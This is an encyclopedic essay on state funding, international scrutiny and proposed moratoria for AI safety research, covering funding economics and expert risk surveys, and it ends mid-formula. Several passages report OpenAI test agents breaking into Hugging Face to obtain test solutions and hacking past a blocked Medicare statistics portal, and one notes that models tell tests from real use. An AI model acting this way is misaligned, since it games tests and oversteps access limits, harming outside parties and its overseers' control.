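# Public funding and international scrutiny of AI safety research, and the dispute over a moratorium on AI research

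## What would be funded, scrutinised or stopped

AI safety research aims to find out whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause serious harm, and to prevent that harm. A system can do damage by accident, for instance by writing faulty code that someone relies on. People can misuse a system, for instance to break into computer networks. Humans can also lose control of a system, so that it keeps acting and nobody has a clear way to stop it. Governments now face calls to fund safety research, to open that research and its findings to experts from other countries, and to slow or halt research on AI itself.

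The requests match the distinction Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* draws between safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, but writes for himself.) Public money would pay for safety progress, outside scrutiny would improve risk evaluation, and a halt is the bluntest form of capability restraint. A government can grant one request and refuse the others, and much of the dispute is over which combination makes sense.

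Whoever decides what to fund, scrutinise or stop will have incomplete evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 independent experts, describes this as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may choose ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to risks in the meantime.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general ability that any model has reached. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and involves several overlapping stages. Proposals for oversight or restraint act on different stages, so two that sound alike can have little in common.

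Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections (the "weights") whenever it makes mistakes. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, does not follow instructions. Because pretraining needs so many chips, controls on computing power would affect it more than any other stage, and the best-known proposals for a halt would stop training. An open letter of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal from October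 2026 under which factories would make only chips that run existing models and cannot practically train new ones.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. This stage needs less computing power than pretraining but much more human labour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them. A rule that counted only the chips in a pretraining run would therefore miss a growing share of progress.

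Developers alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specifications. Before a model's release, outside examiners can do most at this stage. But test performance does not reliably predict behaviour after release, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected.

Some proposals would apply to AI models well before public release. A company may use a model internally long before customers see it, including to develop the next model, and if it later publishes the weights, it cannot recall them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, sets out five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), they would require risk assessments when a company starts to train a new frontier model, when it starts to use one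 internally, and at release. They would also require a company to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a markedly more capable model to improve the next generation. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

### Safety research and capabilities research

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. By this definition, research on biased algorithms or privacy counts as much as research on bioterrorism. They endorse that result and criticise the many people in the field who reserve the name for catastrophes that future systems might cause. If a legislature funds "AI safety" without defining it, whoever runs the programme must decide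 which definition to use. The narrower one is more useful in the arguments over public funding and a moratorium, because they mostly concern serious harm.

Interpretability is one example of safety research. Researchers examine the computations a model performs between input and output, and try to reconstruct the procedure it follows. They do this because a model's good behaviour under observation may not be enough evidence that it is safe, especially if it can deceive. Another example is the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Testers, sometimes posing as malicious users, try to find out whether a model can do things such as supply instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

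Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. A clear example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems in mathematics or programming and earns a reward for correct answers. Another is distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, since it needs a teacher that already exists, but it spreads abilities quickly and cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one student model at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, excluding pretraining.

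Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) belongs in both categories. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list it among the methods for reducing harm. OpenAI's researchers applied it to the language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, about 13,000 according to *From Tokens To Agents*. They then judged which of its outputs were better, and further training made the preferred kind of answer more likely. The resulting model followed explicit constraints more reliably and was also a far better product. People judging the outputs preferred those of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the judges preferred the new one 85% of the time (plus or minus three points).

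Matching a model more than a hundred times larger is a capabilities result by any commercial standard. The small model did not necessarily learn harder mathematics, because the judges measured which answers people liked, and part of the gain probably came from bringing out abilities that the base model already had. That difference may not matter much to a company deciding whether it has something to sell.

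People who know RLHF well disagree about whether it sped up AI development. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this brought human-level AI closer by 8 to 16 weeks. A defender of the research guessed that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have caused a delay of one to four weeks. The disagreement is over whether training on good sample dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and whether someone else would soon have developed RLHF anyway.

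*Safety isn't safety without a social model* generalises the critic's worry, claiming that advances in safety almost always speed up AI. One of its examples is interpretability, because developers who understand their models better can build the next ones faster. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that some work on alignment (getting a model to act as intended) may make the model more useful to malicious people, and asks that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of that risk. These points are fair, but the distinction still holds. Almost any knowledge of a machine helps the people who build it, so a funder needs to compare how much it helps them with how much danger it removes.

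A practical way to distinguish safety research from capabilities research is to ask what result would count as success. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show that there are things nobody can make the system do. A capabilities team can report a test score of 99.9% as a success, but a safety team has to explain the remaining 0.1%. A grant application that promises only a higher average score is therefore probably capabilities research, whatever its title.

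Whether safety research needs newer models bears directly on the case for a halt. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* sets out the view that safety researchers can achieve much with theory and older models such as GPT-2, and that newer models bring new dangers and little help. The opposing view is that progress in safety is closely tied to progress in capabilities. The defender of RLHF supplied some evidence for the opposing view when one of his own predictions failed. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue a question before a human judge, to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

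### From a pause to a moratorium

The terms for restraint are as confusing as the terms for research. A pause is a short, often voluntary halt by one or more developers. For example, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller internal research.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it more exactly as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI to automate AI research fit this definition, but a rule that makes companies hold back finished models for longer safety tests does not, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. *Pacing the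 Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but leaves open when anyone should use them.

Part of the argument for pacing is that it gives safety researchers more time with each generation of models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers double their speed, each generation is replaced in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to use its abilities. How much this hinders them depends on the question above, whether they need the newest models at all.

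A moratorium is a binding halt to a defined kind of AI research or development, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a very broad moratorium, a worldwide stop to the development and deployment of frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can proceed without risking catastrophe, which they say could take decades. They distinguish this "Halt" from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments stop this work on demand, which a country could want even if it hoped never to use it.

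Writers use these terms inconsistently. Amodei rejects a general stop, calling stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but the same essay describes Anthropic's own steps to slow down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses "pause" for a halt to AI research and development that would open the way to an international agreement. It is safer to classify a measure by whom it binds, which stage of development it stops, and what would end it than by its label.

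In United States politics, "AI moratorium" has also meant a federal ban on state laws about AI. The House of Representatives passed a bill containing a ten-year ban in May 2025, and the Senate removed the ban in July. Some local governments have also halted data centre construction, often because of concerns about electricity and water use. Neither measure stops AI research, though a shortage of data centres could slow it.

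### Who does the research, and who publishes it

Companies do safety research on their own models, to which they have the fullest access. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has recently moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Universities and non-profit groups also contribute, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, houses the secretariat of the international report, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

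Academic and non-profit researchers can generally publish what they find, but companies decide what to disclose about their models beyond what the law requires. Although twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their frontier models in 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test the most advanced models, especially those used only inside the companies. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but it may also prevent government-funded outside researchers from examining the systems that matter most.

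### The positions, and the order of decisions

Four positions recur in the debate.

- **Fund and continue.** Advocates of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts at nearly any intellectual task, hold that technical safety research can avert disaster while development goes on at speed.
- **Fund and slow.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants capabilities to advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio likewise favours slowing down and investing in safety.
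- **Halt first.** Barnett and Scher believe that every course except building an Off Switch and eventually halting carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.
- **Doubt.** Others think that AGI is impossible or far off, or that existing laws and companies' own interests will keep it safe, so that the danger merits none of these measures.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that, with stakes this high, one should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. This is a reasonable argument for spending some money on studying the risks, but a weaker one for a worldwide halt, which would have serious drawbacks of its own.

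The less disruptive decisions can therefore come first. A legislator or official has to decide whether the state has a duty to pay for safety research, then how much it should pay and for what, and then who should check the results, including which foreign experts. The choice between stopping, slowing and continuing AI research comes last because it is the most disruptive and because research and scrutiny may change the answer. Lifland would reverse this order. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to allow time to settle the other questions.

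## Whether the state has a duty to pay for AI safety research

The usual case for public funding combines a claim about risk, a claim about government and a claim about markets. Set out as numbered premises, it goes like this:

1. AI developers expose people to a risk of grave harm without their consent.
2. A state owes its people protection against grave risks that others impose on them.
3. Private actors will pay for too little of the research that would reduce the risk.
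4. So the state should pay for that research.

The conclusion also depends on the research having some chance of working, and on public funding being a sensible way to protect people when the state could regulate developers instead.

### Harm to people outside the companies

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 give the claim about imposed risk some factual support. Both involved AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task over many steps.

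Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the test measured hacking ability, and the agents broke in to get the test's solutions, which they took from a Hugging Face database. They also entered four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face did not know at first who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and advised users to replace their access tokens. The company had to rebuild machines, bring in forensic specialists and notify the police. Safety filters on commercial AI models blocked its analysis of the attack logs because they could not distinguish the victim from an attacker, so it ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers instead.

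The Australian case came first but took longer to surface. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked the agent from certain information, and the agent hacked its way in. It read aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Documents released in parliament, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, but the company did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later.

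Hugging Face, the Australian government and the people whose data they hold had not agreed to take part in a test, so developers already expose outsiders to harm without asking them. The harm was small, though. Hugging Face later found that the agents had reached no customer content except a set of test solutions. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor".

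The incidents are weak evidence of grave harm, but they show how a more serious incident could begin. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, and the isolated environment for the July test did not contain them. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took nearly two months to record the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect it.

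Using AI, or electing governments that allow it, is a very thin kind of consent to AI, though a defender of the developers could appeal to it. It also does not match what people say when asked. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of American adults preferred safe development to racing for extremely powerful AI.

The objection that everyone imposes risks on everyone else is harder to answer. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and a society that banned all such risks could not function. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this test, since pedestrians also need buses and ambulances, and most countries make drivers carry insurance. Frontier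 AI meets it less clearly. Its benefits may be very large, but a handful of companies decide how much risk to take. Researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions also point out, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), that most of the risks may come from a few countries while the consequences affect the whole world. The first premise is defensible if it is limited to risks that people bear on unfair terms, but if it covered all risks imposed without consent, it would condemn far too much, including ordinary activities such as driving.

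### Protection as a duty of the state

Protecting people from one another is about the least controversial thing a state does. Even Robert Nozick, who defends a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), says it should protect people against force, theft and fraud.

Courts have differed on how far a state must protect people from danger. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion that had killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. Experts had warned of the danger two years earlier, and the authorities had done too little about it. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life, which it read as requiring states to take preventive measures against dangerous activities. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), however, the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's due process clause does not generally require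 a state to protect people from private violence. Neither case was about paying for research, but a European campaigner for such funding can appeal to a legal duty to take preventive measures, while an American one may have to rely on a moral duty.

In the Turkish case, the authorities knew about a specific danger at a specific site. Nobody knows nearly as much about an AI catastrophe, so the strength of the duty depends partly on how likely such a catastrophe is.

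### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of forecasting short-range questions about politics and economics. The participants debated one another for months before giving their final estimates.

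| Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
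| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |

The AI researchers' estimates varied widely around the medians. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, while many others put the chance close to zero.

Sceptics rightly object that these numbers are guesses. The surveyed researchers gave a higher figure for catastrophe through loss of control than for catastrophe from AI in general, although loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered the two questions, but large random groups should not differ in this direction. Only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and worried people may be more willing to answer. Superforecasters' good records on elections and oil prices don't show that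 they can predict human extinction, on which nobody has a record. Both exercises also predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are poor evidence of what the same people would say now.

Guesswork in the estimates justifies distrusting a precise figure, but not setting the figure at zero. Someone unsure whether to trust the AI experts or the superforecasters could weight their extinction estimates equally and arrive at about 1.7%. Treating the risk as negligible requires near certainty that the optimists are right. Experts can also underestimate AI progress. Bengio recalls that before ChatGPT he and most other AI researchers thought its abilities were decades away. If nobody knows the probability, research that would help estimate it becomes more valuable.

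A related objection is that a tiny chance of a vast harm could justify any budget at all. In an extreme version, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. He can always promise enough to make handing it over look like a good bet, however little you believe him. A treasury that reasoned this way would let whoever described the biggest disaster dictate its spending.

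However, the estimates in the table are not tiny in this sense, and governments act on smaller chances. NASA spent more than $300 million on a mission that struck a harmless asteroid in 2022 to practise deflecting a dangerous one.

The objection has more force against claims about what a particular research programme would achieve. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% and a programme removes a thousandth of it. Each living person's risk then falls by 1 in 100,000. Governments already fund crash barriers and set air-quality rules to achieve similarly small reductions, and the methods they use to value those reductions can also show how large a budget the programme justifies. But if the programme removed only a billionth of the risk, and its defenders made up the difference by counting trillions of future people, the objection would be a good one. Nobody has measured which of these cases is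 closer to the truth, so a funder should ask applicants how their work would reduce the risk, and not settle for a description of how bad the catastrophe would be.

### People alive now, future people and rights

The argument can rest on different moral foundations, and they support different conclusions.

The least demanding argument for such a duty counts only people alive today. An event that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million of them. Any government that pays to prevent road deaths already accepts this kind of reasoning, so few people reject it outright, though they dispute the details. A treasury usually counts only its own citizens, which makes the total much smaller for a small country, and some critics of cost-benefit analysis object to putting a price on lives at all.

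The stakes are far larger if future generations count, because extinction would also prevent them from existing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. If he is right, preventing extinction deserves far more money than preventing disasters that humanity could recover from.

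Philosophers with "person-affecting" views reject this argument. They hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that people who never exist lose nothing. Others accept that future lives matter but doubt that anyone can predict what effects a research grant will have centuries from now. Official cost-benefit analysis also discounts distant benefits heavily. At 3% a year, a benefit that arrives in 200 years counts for about 1/370 as much as the same benefit today.

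An argument from rights can be made without adding up lives. If people have a right that others not endanger them without good reason, a developer who gambles with their safety wrongs them even if the gamble turns out well, and large benefits to other people do not automatically excuse it. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that the language of market failure can leave out this concern. Consequentialists reject the argument because they think only results ultimately matter. Some defenders of rights also have doubts. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson questioned whether anyone has a right against risk itself, as opposed to a right against harm.

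The argument from rights also makes public funding look odd. If the developer is doing wrong, the developer ought to stop or pay, rather than the possible victims paying through their taxes.

The case for public funding should preferably rest on the interests of people alive now. A legislature can accept that argument with the fewest assumptions, and if the probabilities are anywhere near those in the table, it is enough to justify some spending. Advocates therefore do not need to win the philosophical dispute that arises when they start with trillions of future people.

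### Why companies buy too little safety

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be stopped from using. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate as an example and contrast it with an oil reserve, which owners can fence off and use up. Much of the knowledge from safety research is like the climate in this respect. Once researchers publish a way to detect deception in a model, any developer can use it, and everyone who lives alongside the models benefits.

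Suppose such a method costs 10 to develop. It is worth 4 to each of five AI firms, because it saves them embarrassing failures, and 100 to the public, because it makes a catastrophe less likely. The total value is 120, but a firm that paid the full cost itself would spend 10 to gain 4, so no firm pays for it.

The firms could solve this problem without public money. They would gain 20 between them, so each could contribute 2 and come out ahead. But each firm does better if the others pay. If four firms split the bill, each pays 2.5 and gains 1.5 overall, while the fifth pays nothing and gains 4. Economists call this free-riding, and an industry body with strict rules might overcome it.

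If the cost rises to 30, the firms' combined gain of 20 no longer covers it, so even a perfectly cooperative industry would not develop the method, although its total value is still 120. The public's benefit of 100 is an externality, meaning it goes to people who took no part in the decision. The argument for public money is strongest here, because no arrangement among the firms will make them count that benefit.

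The same arithmetic can count against public funding. If one firm valued the original method at 12, the firm would develop it anyway, and a government that spent 10 on it would gain nothing new. RLHF was probably such a case, because it turned base models into something people wanted to use. Public money is likely to make the most difference where research improves safety but does little for sales.

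Critics of public funding reply that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their products safe. This is true for ordinary failures, since a bank will not keep paying for a chatbot that leaks its clients' data. Bengio answers that safety and profit sometimes diverge, citing fossil fuels and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects.

The Hugging Face incident, a closer example, happened during an internal test, before any customer was involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, the activity did not affect the company's customer data, product functionality or availability. Customers who care only about the product have little reason to punish a developer for this kind of harm. Reputation still has some effect, since OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards. But it can only have that effect when the public finds out, and Australia waited almost three months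 to be told.

Legal liability could give developers a stronger reason to fund safety research if courts made them pay for all the harm their systems cause. It is unclear how far existing law does this. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a government task force is considering whether the Medicare intrusion broke the law, and whether current law suits AI agents at all. Even with better legislation, damages would deter moderate harms much better than the worst ones, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and a large enough catastrophe might leave no courts to sue in.

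### Where the public-good label fails

Safety research is only partly a public good, and the exceptions affect what public money can achieve.

A method that its developer keeps secret is not a public good, since other firms cannot use it. Blomquist and colleagues also note that research depends on computing power, money and skilled people, which are limited and can be withheld from others. They think knowledge tends to spread eventually, because researchers in the field usually publish openly. Researchers may stop doing so when a method gives one company or country an advantage over its rivals. Public funding creates a public good only if the results reach the people who need them.

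Sharing safety research is not always desirable, because some of it also advances capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues list incident response procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content as work that does not advance capabilities, so these are fairly easy to share. They find research on alignment and on supervising very capable systems harder to separate from capabilities research. A government that fears its rivals may not want to publish that research, even if doing so would make everyone safer.

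The largest exception arises when everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, which economists call a "weakest-link" problem. If three developers' precautions rate 9, 8 and 2 out of 10, and a catastrophe at any one of them would harm everybody, the world is about as safe as the developer rated 2. A grant that raises the best developer from 9 to 10 then achieves almost nothing. Blomquist and colleagues compare the problem to disease control, because an outbreak in one place can cross borders.

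Other safety problems are closer to "best-shot" problems, where a single success is enough for everyone. If one team found a reliable way to prove that a model will stay within its limits, every developer could adopt it. Public research funding suits these problems very well, but it does little for weakest-link problems unless something, usually regulation, also makes careless developers use the results.

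The Hugging Face incident involved both a lack of scientific knowledge and a lack of caution. ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, a post from an advocacy group that wants Congress to fund research on reliable AI, treats the incident as evidence that the science has fallen behind. This is partly right, because nobody could have inspected the models beforehand and predicted that they would attack another company to get test answers. But OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in released products to measure the models' full hacking ability. Neither a more cautious test nor a quicker warning to the Australian government would have required new science.

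Calling safety a public good can also have political drawbacks. Blomquist and colleagues warn that if safety becomes everyone's responsibility, the leading developers and states may feel less responsible for it. Companies might also invest less if they expect to give their results away. Officials who use the public-good argument to justify spending should therefore be careful not to excuse the companies.

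### What the world spends now

Nobody has a good estimate of how much the world spends on AI safety research. In March 2025 Fox put global spending on alignment, which he defined broadly, at less than $400 million a year. He took an earlier estimate of $176 million for philanthropy, companies and universities, added $100 million for government AI safety institutes, and left a generous margin for error. Even $400 million would be only about 0.3% of the $131.5 billion that venture capitalists invested in AI start-ups in 2024.

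Fox calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The company share of the earlier estimate, about $32 million, is especially uncertain. It was based on guesses about the number of safety researchers at four firms, multiplied by roughly twice their salaries, so it may have missed a lot of spending on computing. However, the comparison with venture capital leaves out what large technology companies spend on AI from their own revenue. Counting that spending would make the safety share smaller.

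The figure is also out of date. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, gave roughly $400 million in 2025, as much as Fox's upper limit for the whole world. Rough public figures for the main grant-makers add up to about $550 million for 2025 and perhaps $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals rely on best guesses and announced plans. They count some money twice, because grant-makers fund one another, and they include training and policy work as well as research. Even so, philanthropic funding in 2026 is probably several times what it was when Fox wrote.

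Staff numbers are another rough measure. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested in March that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. She compared the companies' investment in safety roles to a "rounding error" next to their spending on more powerful systems. Her estimate appeared in an opinion column, before Anthropic's recent transfers of staff to safety work. Job titles are also a poor guide when the same engineer may work on both safety and more powerful systems.

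Whether safety research is underfunded depends on how much the next million dollars would reduce the risk. A small share of spending does not prove a shortage, just as shipping companies don't need to spend as much on lifeboats as on ships. Fox expected plenty of "low-hanging fruit" because spending was so low, but philanthropy is growing so fast that some of it has probably gone.

The source of AI safety funding may now be a better argument for public funding than the amount. Most of the philanthropic money comes from a few very rich donors, who can change their minds. One of the new funders, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI. A legislature has its own faults as a funder, but it does not depend on an AI company's share price in the same way.

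### From protection to public payment

A state could accept the arguments so far and still decline to pay, by ordering developers to do the research themselves. Drug regulators similarly make pharmaceutical companies run and pay for clinical trials. The people who create the risk would then pay for the research, as the argument from rights requires.

Regulation can replace some public spending on research but not all of it, because a regulator needs to know which tests to require. Drug regulators can rely on long-established trial methods, many of which public money helped to develop. Nobody has an equally trusted method for showing that a frontier model is safe. Without its own researchers, or independent ones whom it pays, a government would have to rely on the developers to say which tests are adequate. The state could recover the cost of this research from developers through a levy, which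 would answer the complaint that victims should not have to pay.

ARI offers precedents for direct federal funding. It credits the US National Institutes of Health with increasing the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment, and it cites the Human Genome Project as a public good on which later discoveries could build. These examples show that a government can fund difficult science well. They are weaker evidence that companies would use the results of safety research, because drug companies could profit from the science, whereas an AI developer may have no commercial reason to adopt a method that mainly protects third parties.

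Research might also fail, and Fox does not assume that anyone can solve alignment for AI systems more capable than humans. He argues that if a serious and well-funded attempt made no progress, policymakers would have learned something important. This is a good reason to fund a programme for several years and then examine the results closely, but not to fund one indefinitely, because then no result could ever count against it.

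Another question is which state should pay. Australia owes protection to Australians, but the company whose agent entered the Medicare portal is American, so the United States has more power over it. Suppose again that a method costs 10 and is worth 100 to the public worldwide. A country that receives a quarter of the benefit gains 25 and should pay for the method even if nobody else contributes. A country that receives a twentieth gains only 5, so paying for the method alone would not be in its own interests.

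The United States and a few other large countries therefore have good reason to act alone, and their spending would also benefit everyone else. Smaller countries get better value by pooling their money. Fox proposes a government-backed Global Alignment Fund, which countries without frontier models might join in return for access to those models. Countries don't need to wait for a global agreement. Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear, aviation and food safety all developed at national or regional level before international standards existed.

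### Present harms and future ones

Some critics would accept state spending on the harms of AI but would direct it to people whom AI is already hurting. When the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the harms of AI are real and present, and that they come from the people and companies who deploy automated systems. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, one of the clearest examples, the tax authority used a risk-scoring model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

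Bengio says people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it draws attention away from human rights. He replies that nobody asks campaigners to stop talking about climate change for fear of distracting from child labour. This is a fair answer about attention, since a democracy can discuss several problems at once, but it does not settle how to spend public money, because a government that funds safety research has less left for other problems.

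However, research on catastrophic risk competes for money much more directly with other research than with remedies for people already harmed by automated decisions. The Dutch parents mainly needed compensation, lawful rules and officials willing to overrule a score, and new research would have been a small part of the remedy. Research on catastrophic risk also overlaps with research on present harms, because a tool that reveals why a model reached its decision can expose discrimination as well as a hidden objective.

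When existing harms and catastrophic risk compete for public money, much of the decision should depend on timing. Existing victims have the better claim to money for compensation and enforcement, because the harm is certain and the state knows how to put much of it right. There is a strong case for spending part of the research budget on catastrophic risk, because the research may take many years and would be useless if it began after the catastrophe. A government that paid for this research by cutting the enforcement of discrimination law would be withdrawing protection from people it knows are in danger, and the argument from a duty to protect does not justify that.

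## How much public money the argument supports

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies to AI the method governments use to value small reductions in the risk of death. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, concludes that in most of the scenarios he considers, the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its GDP every year to reduce the existential risk from AI. According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that is more than $310 billion a year. It is well over a hundred times what philanthropists are likely to give for this purpose in 2026.

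Jones reaches this figure with a formal model, but he starts from a much simpler sum, which holds up better.

### The price of a 1% risk

The value of a statistical life is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. It is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks to their own lives. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. US agencies use a value of about $10 million or more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

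At this value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next twenty years, the country could spread the payment over that time at $5,000 a person each year, or nearly 6% of GDP, which Jones rounds to 5%. His 1% risk of extinction is a round benchmark, lower than the median of 5% in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

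The calculation gives the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. The spending would be worth $50,000 a person if it removed half the risk, and nothing if it removed none. Jones acknowledges this in slides from August 2025, where he calls the calculation incomplete without an estimate of how effective the spending would be.

He also compares AI with Covid-19. The pandemic had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans responded by cutting back economic activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP. He argues that they should be willing to give up a similar amount in response to a risk from AI that is at least as large.

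The comparison is good evidence that a rich country will accept large losses to avoid deaths, but poor evidence of how much it should accept. Jones says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. An earlier paper he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and found that society would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, seven times what it gave up. People also knew they could lower their chance of catching Covid that week by staying at home, whereas taxpayers who fund a research grant can't be sure it will reduce their risk from AI.

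### The formal model

Jones's model is meant to fill the gap about effectiveness. It takes the development of AI as given and asks how much of its income a society should give up to make AI safer. A typical person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. A single catastrophe may kill everyone at the end of a period of T years, and if it doesn't, life goes on. The person chooses x to maximise

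u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

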